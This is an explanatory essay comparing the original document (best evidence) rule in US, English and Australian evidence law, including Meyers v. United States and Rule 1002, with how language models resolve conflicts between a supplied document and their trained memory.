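# The Original Document Rule in Evidence Law and How AI Models Treat Supplied Sources

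## What the original document rule is and what it has to do with language models

In evidence law, the original document rule, also called the best evidence rule, requires a party who wants to prove the contents of a document in court to produce the document itself, unless an exception applies. Its main purpose is to put the exact wording before the court instead of someone's recollection of it. A similar problem arises with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they can draw an answer from a document the user supplies or from what they learned in training, and the two sometimes disagree.

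In a dispute over how much notice a tenant had to give, the landlord's witness testifies from memory that the lease requires thirty days. The signed lease is at the landlord's office. The tenant's lawyer objects, and the judge keeps the testimony from the jury because the landlord has the lease and can bring it. A chatbot can make a similar mistake when a user pastes in a lease and asks how much notice it requires. Suppose the lease follows a widely used form with a thirty-day notice period, but the parties changed the period to sixty days in this copy, and the model answers "thirty". This example is hypothetical, and experiments would be needed to show how often real models make this mistake. The model's answer is odder than the witness's testimony in one respect, because the model gives the usual wording even though it has the actual lease in its input, while the witness is reciting a lease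 that is somewhere else.

### Rule 1002 and the rules around it

The Federal Rules of Evidence govern proceedings in US federal courts. Under Rule 1002 in the official text, the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), a party who wants to prove what a writing, recording or photograph contains must produce the original, unless other federal rules or "a federal statute" provide otherwise. States have their own versions. Texas's *Rule 1002. Requirement of the Original* differs from the federal wording only in replacing "a federal statute" with "other law."

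A writing is any set of letters, words, numbers or their equivalent, in any form. Electronic information counts, so the rule covers spreadsheets and text messages as well as paper contracts. According to the drafters' notes in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence*, the rule seldom affects ordinary photographs, because a witness usually confirms that the picture matches a scene he saw, and the picture then illustrates his testimony. The rule does matter when the picture is itself the proof, as with an X-ray or a robbery captured only by an automatic camera.

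The federal rules impose no general duty to bring the strongest proof available, though the name "best evidence rule" suggests one. Rule 402 makes relevant evidence admissible unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule excludes it, and Rule 1002 is a narrow exclusion that concerns only proof of the contents of a writing, recording or photograph. A witness may describe a broken ladder that isn't in court, or testify that someone paid a bill even if no one produces the receipt.

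Rule 1002 belongs to a group of eight:

- **Rule 1001** defines the terms, including "original" (for electronic information, any accurate printout or other readable output) and "duplicate" (a copy made by a process that accurately reproduces the original, such as photocopying).
- **Rule 1002** requires the original to prove contents.
- **Rule 1003** admits a duplicate as readily as the original, unless someone raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity or the circumstances make the duplicate unfair.
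- **Rule 1004** admits other proof when the originals are gone through no bad faith of the party offering the proof, when no court process can obtain one, when the opponent holds the original and fails to produce it after notice, or when the document is not closely related to a controlling issue.
- **Rule 1005** allows copies of public records if an official certifies them or a witness has compared them with the original.
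- **Rule 1006** allows summaries of material too bulky to examine in court, provided the other parties can inspect what lies underneath.
- **Rule 1007** lets a party prove contents through the opposing party's own testimony, deposition or written statement.
- **Rule 1008** divides the factual questions between judge and jury.

Secondary evidence is lawyers' term for any proof of a document's contents other than the original, such as a handwritten copy or testimony from the landlord's witness. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted the latest amendment to the Federal Rules in April, and it took effect on December 1. The amendment changes only Rule 801, on hearsay (broadly, out-of-court statements that a party offers as proof of what they assert), so these eight rules remain the same.

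### Admissibility and weight

The proponent is the party who offers a piece of evidence and must show that it meets the rules. The judge decides whether the evidence is admissible, meaning whether the jury may hear or see it. The jury then decides its weight, which is how far to believe it and how much it proves. In a trial without a jury, the judge does both jobs.

Suppose the landlord claims that a fire destroyed the lease. Rule 1004 lets the witness testify from memory if there was a fire and the landlord did not start it in bad faith to get rid of the document. The judge first decides whether these conditions are met. The landlord must show that the claim is more likely true than not, the standard the Supreme Court set in *Bourjaily v. United States* in 1987 (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The judge may consider material that the jury could never see, because the only evidence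 rules that bind the judge at this stage are those on privilege, which protect confidences such as those between lawyer and client.

If the landlord succeeds, the witness testifies, and the tenant may still attack the witness's memory in front of the jury. Under Rule 1008, the jury decides whether the lease ever existed, whether another document produced at trial is the original, and whether the testimony accurately reflects the lease's contents. So the jury can reject testimony that the judge admitted.

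A court either admits evidence or excludes it, but jurors can give admitted evidence any degree of weight. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026), a paper on digital evidence, quantifies weight. A detector with a true positive rate of 99 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent has a likelihood ratio of about 99, so a positive result multiplies the odds by 99. Suppose the detector looks for fake photographs. After a positive result, a juror who began with a 1 percent suspicion that a photograph was fake should end at 50 percent, and one who began at 50 percent should end at 99 percent. The same admissible result can therefore leave a juror nearly certain or completely undecided, depending on what else the juror has heard.

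Even courts confuse the two decisions. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reports that many courts had treated the requirements for expert testimony as questions of weight, leaving the jury to decide what the judge should have settled. A 2023 amendment addressed this for experts. In May 2026 the committee proposed, for public comment, adding the more-likely-than-not standard to the general rule on admissibility.

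The committee is also considering a new Rule 707, on when a court should admit AI output that a party offers without an expert witness, but it recommended no action on that rule for now. Rule 707 concerns AI output as courtroom evidence, whereas the comparison with the original document rule is about whether people who build and test models can learn anything from courtroom practice.

### What a model stores and what it reads

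A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts the next token better. The model can better complete "The capital of France is" if its weights encode the answer, so training leaves a great many facts encoded in them. Because each fact is spread across many weights, nobody can simply look up what a model has learned about a standard lease.

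Model memory is what a model learned in training and can state without a document. Papers call it parametric knowledge, after "parameters", another word for the weights. It does not change until developers train the model further. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026), a paper on using models to draw recommendations from large bodies of text, so lists "static training knowledge" among the models' limitations.

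A document can instead reach the model through its input, when a user pastes it in, a developer includes it with the instructions, or a search tool fetches it. The search method is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, which *AI-Voyager* (2026), a paper on AI for civic reasoning, describes as conditioning a model's output on external passages. A document that arrives in any of these ways is a supplied source. It influences the answer for as long as it remains in the input and does not change the model's weights.

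A little notation makes the relation between the two exact. For each token $y_t$ of its answer, the model computes

$$p_\theta(y_t \mid d, q, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $d$ for the supplied source, $q$ for the question and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer already written. The expression is the probability of each possible next token, given everything in the input. Take $d$ away and the result is a closed-book answer, the answer the model gives to the question with no document supplied. That gives a tester a way to find out what model memory holds on a point.

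A context-memory conflict occurs when the supplied source contradicts model memory. With the altered lease, the closed-book answer about the standard form is "thirty", but the supplied copy reads "sixty". An override is an error in which the model answers a question about the contents of the supplied source from model memory, such as answering "thirty" when the user asks for the period in the copy. The opposite error, false adoption, occurs when a user asks what is true and the model repeats a false claim from the supplied source as fact.

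Researchers often use the broad term "hallucination" for both. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds, in which the output deviates from the user's input, from text the model generated earlier, or from factual knowledge. The override in the lease example deviates from the input, and would do so even if every other lease in the country required thirty days.

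The formula shows a difference between language models and courtrooms that no choice of wording can remove. This is an inference from how the two systems work, not an experimental finding. A judge can exclude the witness's recital, and the jury then decides without it. Nobody can exclude $\theta$ from the calculation, because the model reads the lease using the same weights that encode "thirty" and could not process English without them. Developers can hope to change how much the stored answer counts relative to the supplied one. In legal terms, they can adjust the weight of the model's memory but cannot rule it inadmissible.

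### Why a legal rule might guide AI design

Rule 1002 does not bind a chatbot, but there is a broader argument for borrowing from law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that applies law to AI alignment, the problem of deciding how AI systems should behave and getting them to do so. It stresses two advantages of law. Democratic societies make law through public and accountable procedures, while companies write most of the documents that now guide AI systems. Law is also detailed because courts have had to apply it to many real disputes, while the companies' documents have traditionally offered few worked cases.

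Nearly all of the original document rule's value for language models comes from the second advantage, its detail. Congress enacted the Federal Rules for trials, so the legitimacy they get from Congress does not extend to a chatbot reading a lease. The detail may well carry over, because someone designing a model that works from documents has to decide when a copy is good enough and what to do when the original is missing, and lawyers have long argued about both.

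Kolt and colleagues distinguish three uses of law:

1. The content of legal rules can set a target for behaviour. An AI system that writes advertisements should not make fraudulent claims, just as a human marketer should not.
2. Methods of legal interpretation can guide a system's reasoning when its instructions are vague. Their example is a system whose developer has told it to "respect privacy" and whose user asks it to unmask anonymous social media accounts.
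3. Legal concepts and institutions can serve as a "structural blueprint" for problems of trust and cooperation. Agency law, for instance, limits what an employee may do on an employer's behalf and sometimes obliges the employee to ask for clarification.

The comparison with the original document rule is a case of the third use. The rule's arrangement might transfer to language models: a default in favour of the document, a list of conditions for departing from it, and a burden on whoever wants to depart. Jurors need that arrangement because they cannot inspect a witness's memory. A chatbot's user is in much the same position, since they cannot tell from the answer alone whether it came from the supplied source or from the model's weights. Legal compliance is not at issue, because a model that misreports a lease to a user at home breaks no rule of evidence, and the rule is not a method for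 interpreting vague instructions.

This extends the survey beyond its own examples. For the third use, Kolt and colleagues discuss agency law, the duty of loyalty that trustees and advisers owe, and shareholders' rights. They mention evidence law once, in passing, as an area that new legislation can change.

Kolt and colleagues also acknowledge limits to their approach, several of which apply here. Lawmakers wrote existing law for people, and concepts such as intent do not transfer easily to machines. Rule 1004, for example, depends on whether the proponent lost the original in "bad faith", and it is hard to say what bad faith would be in a model. They regard compliance with law as necessary but not sufficient for good behaviour. They also warn that systems might follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, and that developers might game any measurement of compliance. A model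 could learn to always quote its source and still answer the question wrongly. On the third use, they claim only that legal structures could support new approaches to alignment, or "at the very least expose the shortcomings and limitations of current approaches".

Little work connects this rule to AI. The Nora Foundation's *An Engineer's Tour of the Federal Rules of Evidence* pairs the best evidence rule with a field in a structured format for recording evidence, which concerns record-keeping, not how a model treats a document. No published test or training method for language models appears to use the original document rule, so the comparison is an inference from two separate literatures.

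## Why the law prefers the original, and why some countries dropped the rule

English judges once demanded much more than Rule 1002 does. In *Ford v. Hopkins* in 1700, Chief Justice Holt asked for "the best proof that the nature of the thing will afford", and Lord Hardwicke used nearly the same words in *Omychund v. Barker* in 1744 (some reference works wrongly date the case to 1780). Sir Geoffrey Gilbert, a judge whose treatise on evidence appeared in 1754, tried to organize all of evidence law around this principle. William Blackstone repeated it in his *Commentaries*, and Simon Greenleaf made it central to his American textbook of 1842.

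The principle then narrowed. In *Should the Courts Incorporate a Best Evidence Rule*, Imwinkelried (1999) recounts how James Bradley Thayer pointed out in 1898 that courts had never generally excluded evidence because something better existed, and had done so only for documents. Congress enacted that narrow version in the Federal Rules in 1975.

The demand for the original document also has an older root. *Even Better Than the Real Thing* (Miller, 2008) describes a time when people treated a deed as the right itself, not merely as evidence of it. John Henry Wigmore, who wrote the best-known American treatise on evidence, called this the "medieval mind". A party who sued on a deed had to declare that he could produce it in court, and if he could not, he lost whatever the deed had given him. Traces of this severity remained in 1814, when a Connecticut man sued to remove an alleged squatter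 from his land. He had a certified copy of his deed, which the town clerk had properly recorded, but he neither produced the original nor explained its absence. The state's highest court held that the trial judge was right to reject the copy.

### What the original protects

Nearly all writers give accuracy as the main reason for the rule. Charles McCormick's treatise on evidence warns that "a slight variation of words may mean a great difference in rights." A will that leaves a house to "my surviving children" may give it to different people than one that leaves it to "my children," and a witness could easily forget the extra word. According to vLex's *§ 30.02 Rationale*, a chapter of a legal treatise, the rule developed when clerks copied documents by hand and made mistakes, and the testimony of someone who had once read the document was perhaps even less reliable.

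Courts sometimes relax the rule when the risk of error is small. Most people can recall a simple, familiar trademark more reliably than a clause in a lease, for example. In *United States v. Yamin* (1989), a witness testified that she had bought watches with counterfeit trademarks from the defendant, but the prosecution did not produce the watches. Miller (2012), in *Evidence*, reports that the appeal court saw no error, partly because people are unlikely to misremember such a trademark.

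Preventing fraud is the second traditional reason for the rule, and a weaker one. A federal appeal court wrote in 1924 that the rule exists to prevent fraud as well as error, but other lawyers dispute this. The rule serves that purpose badly because it excludes an honest witness's account of a lease as well as a dishonest one's. A related idea is that a party who offers a poor substitute may be hiding something. The textbook entry *Best evidence rule* gives this as the purpose of the old general principle, which excluded evidence if its nature suggested that the party had something better.

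Wigmore added that a document's appearance may help show whether it is genuine. Ink, erasures and the pressure of a signature are all clues, and many of them are lost in a copy. The Advisory Committee on Evidence, which drafted the federal rules, discussed this point in a mid-1960s working paper, *Article X, Content of Writings* (Memorandum No. 3). The committee thought modern technology had weakened Wigmore's reason less than it had weakened the argument from accuracy. Photocopiers reproduce the words almost perfectly, but they don't preserve the original ink.

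Completeness matters too, because a copy of one page may omit the clause that changes its meaning. The drafters cited a 1959 case, *Toho Bussan Kaisha v. American President Lines*, in which the court refused photographic copies that a company had made of its account books for the trial. They suspected that the real worry was access rather than forgery, because the books were in Japan, where the other side could not easily examine them. But they admitted that the rule protects completeness only partly, since it does not guarantee that a party will produce every book in a set.

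In *The Best Evidence Principle*, Dale Nance (1988) argued that Thayer's successors had narrowed the idea too far. Under his principle, a party should present the best evidence reasonably available on a disputed fact, whether or not a document is involved. He began with *United States v. Gonzales-Benitez*, in which the defendants objected to informants' testimony about conversations that existed on tape. The court held that the original document rule did not apply, because the dispute concerned the conversations and not the contents of the tapes. Nance faulted the court for assuming that "best evidence" could only mean the original document rule, without asking whether a judge had discretion to insist on the tapes, though he did not claim that the defendants should have won. He also argued that the wider principle explains many accepted rules of evidence better than the alternatives do.

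Imwinkelried objects that such a principle confuses whether evidence is good enough to hear with whether better evidence exists. He was answering a suggestion that courts should admit expert testimony only if the experts had used the best methods open to their field. One proponent described this approach to him as a best evidence rule "with a vengeance". Under it, a judge might exclude a sound study because someone could have run a larger one. Nance's version is milder, because it requires only what is reasonably available. It is also a closer match for a chatbot with a document in its input, because the chatbot can consult the better evidence with almost no effort.

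### The drafters' case against their own rule

Memorandum No. 3, by the people who were about to write the rule into federal law, makes a serious argument for abolishing it. It starts with the rule's origins, when neither side could be made to testify or, in general, to hand over documents. A litigant could bring a separate suit in a court of equity to obtain papers, but only those that supported his own case. If the landlord held the only lease and described it falsely, the tenant had almost no way to prove the description was false. The rule helped the tenant by making the landlord produce the lease or lose the testimony about its terms.

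Pretrial discovery, which lets each side demand the other's documents before trial, removed much of that problem. The tenant can now obtain the lease and read it to the jury. The drafters added that a party is unlikely to give a false account of a document when the opponent can disprove it by producing the original. On this view, the parties' ability to check each other already prevents most of what the rule was meant to prevent.

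The drafters' remaining argument concerned appeals. An appeal court normally overturns a verdict only for an error that probably affected the result. McCormick had therefore proposed that appeal courts ask whether anyone disputed the accuracy of the secondary evidence, and treat the error as harmless if no one did. Recent cases were consistent with his proposal. In *Sauget v. Johnson* (1963), for example, an appeal court allowed a copy of an agreement because the opponent had the original and did not claim on appeal that the two differed. The drafters saw that a trial judge could ask the same question, which would leave the rule with little purpose.

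The drafters still kept the rule for three situations in which discovery fails. A document may be in another country, where obtaining it takes a lot of time and money. A party may not learn that a document matters until the trial has begun. And in criminal cases discovery was limited, partly because the privilege against self-incrimination protects the accused. The official notes in the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 1001. Definitions That Apply to This Article* (2018) repeat all three and cite a 1966 article by Edward Cleary and John Strong. The drafters decided to reduce the waste as far as possible and leave the remaining inconvenience to the party offering the evidence.

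This defence is modest, because the rule still does little in an ordinary civil case where both sides have read the lease. But it shows that the argument for abolition depends on an opponent who can get the original, has a reason to read it, and can tell the jury about any discrepancy.

California's legislature repealed the rule in 1998. Two years earlier, the state's Law Revision Commission had called it "an anachronism" that made sense when people copied by hand and discovery was narrow. According to Daily Journal's *Document summaries in court*, the commission also reasoned that parties ordinarily want to present convincing evidence, which discourages them from offering weak substitutes. A California court now admits secondary evidence of a writing unless there is a genuine dispute about important terms and justice requires exclusion, or admitting it would be unfair. However, a separate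 section still restricts oral testimony about a writing's contents, as FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code* shows.

### From exclusion to weight in England and Australia

In England, judges changed the rule. *Garton v. Hunter*, which the Court of Appeal heard in November 1968, concerned the taxable value of a caravan site. Experts had estimated the site's rental value in two ways, from its profits and from the cost of providing it. The tribunal refused to consider their figures because it thought the rent in an actual lease was better evidence. Lord Denning said that courts now admit all relevant evidence, and that its "goodness or badness" affects only its weight. Alexi's *The question of secondary evidence* reproduces the passage, which makes one exception, that a party who has the original document in his hands must still produce it.

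In *Masquerade Music v. Springsteen* (2001), the Court of Appeal went further. Bruce Springsteen sued a company that had imported CDs of his 1970s recordings, and he relied on written transfers from 1972 to prove that he owned the copyrights. The originals were missing, but one of the former partners and a lawyer who had handled the transfers testified that company minutes had contained them. The importer argued that the judge should have excluded this testimony because Springsteen had barely searched for the papers. The law firm CMS reports in *Best evidence rule laid to rest* that the court rejected this argument and declared that the rule, "long on its deathbed, has finally expired."

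Lord Justice Jonathan Parker replaced the rule with a sliding scale. If a party could readily produce the document, the court will normally refuse secondary evidence as "worthless". If the party genuinely cannot produce it, the court will normally admit the secondary evidence and give it the weight it deserves. In cases between these two, the judge decides based on all the circumstances. Admissibility now depends on weight, so courts still exclude secondary evidence that deserves none.

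In a 2003 case, Post Office Counters claimed money from a worker whose contract required her to make good certain losses. She asked early on for the original records, and the company eventually admitted that it had destroyed them. According to the case summary *Post Office Counters Ltd v Mahida*, the Court of Appeal held that the secondary evidence was admissible in principle. But because the company had not looked after the records, its evidence on the larger sums carried too little weight, and the trial judge should have excluded it. A US court would have addressed the same issue under Rule 1004 by asking whether the company had destroyed the records in bad faith, whereas the English court could also penalise carelessness.

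This flexibility makes outcomes harder to predict. In *Promontoria (Oak) v. Emanuel*, a company that said it had bought a debt tried to prove the purchase with a partly blacked-out copy of the deed. The trial judge allowed it, but the High Court held in 2020 that this was wrong. Guildhall Chambers' *Hugh Sims QC and Oliver Mitchell successful in High Court appeal* (2020) lists the factors the High Court weighed: how much more the original would prove, the nature of the issue, the reason for withholding the original, and the history of the case. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2021. Guildhall Chambers' *Promontoria (Oak) Limited v Emanuel* (2021) describes the appeal as the latest in a line of disputes over blacked-out deeds.

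In a judgment published by The National Archives, the Court of Appeal said that a court interpreting a contract should normally see all of it. Parties may black out parts that are obviously irrelevant if they explain why, but they should usually leave the court to decide what is relevant. There is no absolute rule, and the court must ultimately decide whether it can reach a "safe conclusion" from what it has.

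Australia abolished the common law's rules on "the means of proving the contents of documents" in section 51 of its Evidence Act 1995. Section 48 replaces them with a list of permitted methods, including machine-made copies and, for business records, extracts and summaries. A party may describe a document from memory only if the document is unavailable to that party or no one disputes its existence and contents. Australia therefore dropped the old rule without leaving everything to the judge's view of how much weight the evidence deserves, and its treatment of memory remains close to the American one.

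A party who can easily produce a disputed lease cannot expect to prove its terms from memory in any of these systems. Federal judges exclude the testimony under Rule 1002, the statutes in California and Australia restrict it, and an English judge will normally find it worthless. The reformers mainly abandoned the suspicion of good copies and the need for technical excuses when an original had gone missing.

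### The reasons applied to a language model

What follows is inference from the legal reasons, not an experimental finding.

The argument from accuracy is stronger for a model than for a witness. The landlord's witness once read the lease, but a model that answers "thirty" from memory is drawing on other people's leases and may never have seen this one in training. The legal remedy does not help here, because Rule 1002 works by getting the document into the courtroom, where the jury can read it. The pasted lease is already in the model's input, and the model can still override it with an answer from memory.

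Even when the model has the lease, the user receives the model's account of it, which may contain errors. A developer can make sure the document reaches the model without helping the user check the answer. Quoting the relevant passage and giving its location would help, as long as the quotation is accurate.

Preventing fraud is a weaker reason to prefer the original when an AI model reports what a document says. A model that gives the usual notice period by default doesn't gain from the error as a landlord would from a shorter period. Whoever wrote or altered the document is more likely to be deceiving the reader, which is a reason to doubt the source rather than prefer it. The concern about fraud does apply when one of the parties operates the chatbot. A letting agency's assistant might describe leases in ways that suit the agency, and tenants would then have the same reason as any litigant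 to insist on the text.

Many systems pass only the extracted words to the model, so even a supplied "original" often lacks Wigmore's clues to authenticity, such as ink or a signature. The model's memory may help here in a way that the legal comparison does not suggest. If the closed-book answer for a standard form is "thirty" and the copy reads "sixty", the difference might be a negotiated change or a forgery. The model should still report "sixty" as the period in the copy, but it could add that the figure is unusual.

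Completeness matters more for models than it does in most trials. A search tool often supplies only a few passages from a long document, so it selects what is relevant before the model reads anything. The borrowers in *Promontoria* made much the same objection, arguing that a party who blacks out parts of a deed filters what the court sees. The Court of Appeal's test also works well for models: can the model reach a safe conclusion from the passages it has? If the notice clause begins "Subject to clause 14" and clause 14 is absent, the answer should say that it is missing.

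Memorandum No. 3's case for abolition applies least well to chatbots, because it requires someone who can get the document and has a reason to check it. A user who pasted in the lease can get it more easily than a litigant could through discovery. But people often ask a chatbot about a document because they don't want to read it, and if a search tool found the document, the user may never open it. No opposing lawyer is looking for mistakes, and the prospect of exposure deters a model only if developers have trained it to behave as though someone will check. McCormick's harmless-error test fails for a similar reason, since it depends on someone disputing the accuracy of the evidence, and the user may not know there is anything to dispute.

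In some uses, an opponent will check the model's answer. If a lawyer uses a model to describe a contract in a court filing, the other side will read the contract and point out any errors. A second program that compares every answer with the source could also catch errors. Where such checks are reliable, a developer can be less strict about how the model reaches its answer. An ordinary user with a lease and no lawyer has no such check, so the old reason for the rule applies almost unchanged.

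### Fixed priority or weighing

Memorandum No. 3 raised the concern that its drafters would have to choose between "a large measure of discretion" for the judge and "a fairly elaborate and technical scheme." AI developers face a similar choice. Under a fixed priority, the model reports what the supplied source says unless a listed exception applies, as under Rule 1002. Under weighing, the model compares the source with model memory each time and uses whichever seems more reliable, as an English judge might.

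A small calculation shows when weighing helps. Take a set of context-memory conflicts, and suppose that the model departs from the source in a share $d$ of them. Among those departures, let $a$ be the share in which model memory is right and $b$ the share in which the model would have been right had it followed the source. Compared with always following the source, weighing changes the share of correct answers by

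$$\Delta = d\,(a - b).$$

If the question is what the supplied text says, $a$ is zero, because memory contradicts the text in all of these cases. Weighing memory against the text can then only lose correct answers. If the question is what is true, $a$ may be larger than $b$. Suppose a model departs from its sources in 100 of 1,000 conflicts, and memory is right in 70 of those while the source is right in 20. The departures produce a net gain of 50 correct answers. If the figures were reversed, they would lose 50, so the benefit depends on how well the model chooses when to depart.

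English law reaches the same result for questions about contents by a different route. A supplied source falls at the end of Lord Justice Parker's scale where the party could readily produce the document, so a recital from memory deserves no weight. Lord Denning's one surviving exception, for an original "available in your hands", also covers it. Both legal systems therefore lead to the same advice for a developer about the pasted lease. They differ on damaged scans, missing pages and documents of doubtful origin, where the text in the input may not match the real document and memory may help.

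For those harder cases, a fixed priority is easier to test because the tester knows in advance which answer is correct. But it is rigid, and the landowner in Connecticut lost under such a rule despite having a perfectly good copy, because no listed excuse applied. Weighing adapts better but is harder to supervise. An English judge who gives a document little weight explains why in a public judgment, and a higher court can reverse it, as happened in *Promontoria*. If a model relies on its memory over the source without saying so, the user has no explanation to challenge. A developer who chooses weighing could therefore adopt the proponent's burden from the American rule, and require the model to tell the user whenever it departs from the source and to justify doing so.

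## Questions about what a document says and questions about what happened

Rule 1002 covers only proof of a document's contents, so a tenant can testify that she paid the March rent without producing the receipt, even if she has it. If she wants to testify that the receipt reads "March rent, paid in full", she has to produce it or offer an accepted excuse. According to the notes on North Dakota's *Rule 1002. Requirement of the Original*, the most persistent problem with the rule may be deciding whether it applies.

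### When a party is proving contents

The treatise chapter *Proving Contents* lists three typical situations: the event is itself a written transaction, a party chooses to prove an event with a document, or a witness knows a fact only from reading it.

A deed is the clearest example of a written transaction. The deed itself transfers the land, so proving the transfer requires proving the deed's words. Wills, court judgments and most contracts work the same way. Receipts and marriage records only record events that would have happened without them. New York's guide to its *Best evidence rule* quotes an 1892 opinion by Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, who called such a record "a mere memorandum or declaration of the fact". He saw no reason to rank the sworn testimony of the person who performed the act below a written statement of it.

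The rule still applies to a receipt when a party relies on it to prove payment. If the tenant has forgotten the payment and the receipt is her only proof, she is proving the payment through the document's contents and must produce it.

It is easy to mistake a witness who has only read about a fact for one who knows it firsthand. In *United States v. Rivera-Carrizosa* (1994), which Colin Miller discusses in his textbook, an immigration agent testified that the defendant's birth certificate gave Mexico as his birthplace. The prosecution never produced the certificate, and the appeals court reversed the conviction. In 2010, a Florida court reversed the conviction of a man accused of stealing from a video store because the main evidence was the manager's description of surveillance footage that the jury never saw. By contrast, a New York court held in 2001 that a witness could describe a conversation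 even though a tape of it existed. That witness had heard the conversation as it happened, whereas the store manager was describing a recording.

The rule doesn't cover some testimony about documents because the documents' wording doesn't matter to the testimony. In a North Carolina murder trial, a witness could say she had found a policy insuring the victim's life among the defendant's belongings, since the prosecution wanted to show only that he knew the policy existed. According to the drafters' note to the federal *Rule 1002. Requirement of the Original*, a witness may also testify that she searched records and found no mention of something.

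But it can be hard to separate a document's existence from its terms. The Advisory Committee on Evidence's *Memorandum No. 3* describes a prosecution over a social security check allegedly stolen from the mail. The court applied the rule because the prosecution could hardly identify the check without referring to what was written on it. The drafters wondered whether the court would have applied the rule to stolen banknotes too.

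### Meyers v. United States

A federal appeals court in Washington heard the leading case on this distinction in 1948. Bennett Meyers, an Army officer who became a senior official in aircraft procurement, had secretly owned Aviation Electric, a company that made parts for the Army's suppliers. In October 1947 a Senate subcommittee questioned the company's president, Blériot Lamarre, over two days. Prosecutors then charged Lamarre with three lies: that Meyers had no financial interest in the company, that the company had bought a Cadillac for its own use and not for Meyers, and that the $10,000 spent decorating Meyers's apartment was a gift from Lamarre. Lamarre pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Meyers of getting him to lie.

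To convict Meyers, the prosecution first had to prove what Lamarre had told the senators. A stenographer had recorded all of his testimony, and the transcript ran to 315 typed pages. Instead of offering the transcript, the prosecutor called William Rogers, the committee lawyer who had questioned Lamarre, and asked him for the substance of the testimony. The trial judge said the prosecutor ought to use the transcript but conceded that the law did not require it. Rogers warned that he did not remember the testimony exactly, then summarized it in about half a printed page for each of three topics. The jury did not hear the transcript until the eleventh day of the trial.

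In *Meyers v. United States* (1948), Judge Wilbur Miller wrote for a two-judge majority that the rule did not apply, because "the issue was what Lamarre had said, not what the transcript contained." Anyone who had heard Lamarre could testify to his words, just as the stenographer could. Miller relied on *Herzig v. Swift & Co.* (1945), in which another appeals court allowed oral testimony about a partnership's earnings even though account books recorded them. He also saw no unfairness to Meyers, whose lawyers had the transcript from the second day of the trial onward and could use it to question Rogers.

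Prettyman, dissenting in *Meyers v. United States*, replied that this opportunity was worth little. The statements in the indictment did not appear word for word in the transcript, so someone had to conclude from many answers whether Lamarre had made them. Rogers, who represented the committee that had complained of the lies, gave the jury his own conclusion under oath at the start of the trial. When the defence asked him whether Lamarre had used the word "gift", the prosecutor objected that the transcript "speaks for itself", and the judge agreed. The judge thus allowed Rogers's summary despite the transcript, but relied on the transcript to keep the defence from questioning him about it.

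Prettyman also argued on principle that when one side offers an undisputed record and the other a recollection, courts should insist on the record. Courts hear both of two eyewitnesses because they cannot know in advance which is more accurate, but they can know that an undisputed record is more accurate than a recollection. The cases that treated bystanders' testimony as equal to stenographers' dated from a time when shorthand was unreliable.

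Miller was right about the scope of the rule. Lamarre committed his crime by speaking, and a stenographer's typing error would not have changed what he said. Someone who was in the room could correct the transcript. Phones and cameras also record so much now that a rule excluding every eyewitness to a recorded event would exclude a great many people.

Prettyman was right about reliability, since nobody disputed the transcript and Rogers admitted the limits of his memory. A short, confident summary from a live witness may also leave an impression that remains after two weeks and a long reading. The Advisory Committee on Evidence conceded that the rule might need "stretching" in such a case, although the version Congress enacted still applies only when a party is proving a document's contents. As a compromise, North Dakota's notes state that judges can use their general powers over witnesses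 to require written evidence when it is available.

The original document rule can only give judges the same words to interpret. Prettyman and Miller both read the transcript and still disagreed about what Lamarre had meant. Lamarre had agreed that Meyers owned the business "for all practical purposes", and Prettyman concluded that he had told the senators the truth. Miller stressed a later answer, in which Lamarre said the shares became his own once the company had repaid Meyers's loans.

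### Documents that hardly matter

Sometimes a witness does describe a document's contents, but they matter so little to the case that fetching the original would waste time. Lawyers call such documents collateral, and Rule 1004(d) of the Federal Rules of Evidence excuses the original. The drafters' note to *Rule 1004. Admissibility of Other Evidence of Content* gives two examples. A newspaper suing an advertiser for an unpaid bill doesn't have to produce the issue that carried the advertisement, and an injured streetcar passenger doesn't have to produce the transfer ticket that shows he was a passenger.

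Whether a document is collateral depends on the dispute. If the advertiser refuses to pay because the newspaper misprinted the price, the printed page is central to the case.

McCormick and Wigmore disagreed about how far the exception should go. McCormick would have required the original only when a substantial dispute over its terms seemed probable. Wigmore thought an opponent who wasn't ready to dispute the terms might still fairly want to see them. An earlier model code also required that producing the document be inexpedient, but the federal drafters left that condition out because they thought it would only cause confusion.

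### Documents that settle the matter

The parol evidence rule ("parol" means oral), not the original document rule, determines whether a contract's wording prevails over other things the parties said. LibreTexts' *The Parol Evidence Rule* gives the traditional version, in which a written contract that the parties intend as their complete understanding cancels any earlier or simultaneous promises that add to it or conflict with it. Lawyers call such a contract integrated. The California Supreme Court (2013) used a standard definition of an integrated agreement as "a final expression of one or more terms of an agreement."

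Suppose a landlord and tenant orally agree on thirty days' notice, then sign a final lease that requires sixty. Under the parol evidence rule, they would be bound by the sixty days even if the tenant had a perfect recording of the conversation. Despite its name, the rule is part of contract law rather than evidence law, as Judge Webb explained in a case that depended on it. It covers only agreements made before or at the same time as the lease, so it does not apply to a later agreement to change the lease.

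Unlike a transcript of testimony, a final written contract can replace what was said earlier. This difference weakens Prettyman's argument in dissent that a transcript deserves the same protection as a written contract because the contract is itself merely evidence of an agreement.

A loan contract shows how much can depend on a document's own definitions. Suppose it charges 6 percent a year on $100,000 and defines a year as 360 days, a convention that some lenders use. The interest $I$ is

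$$I = P \times r \times \frac{n}{D}$$

where $P$ is the amount borrowed, $r$ the yearly rate, $n$ the number of days and $D$ the number of days in the contract's year. For 90 days, the borrower owes $100{,}000 \times 0.06 \times 90/360$, or $1,500. With a 365-day year the figure would be $1,479.45, which is $20.55 less. Over a full 365 days the borrower pays $6,083.33, slightly more than 6 percent.

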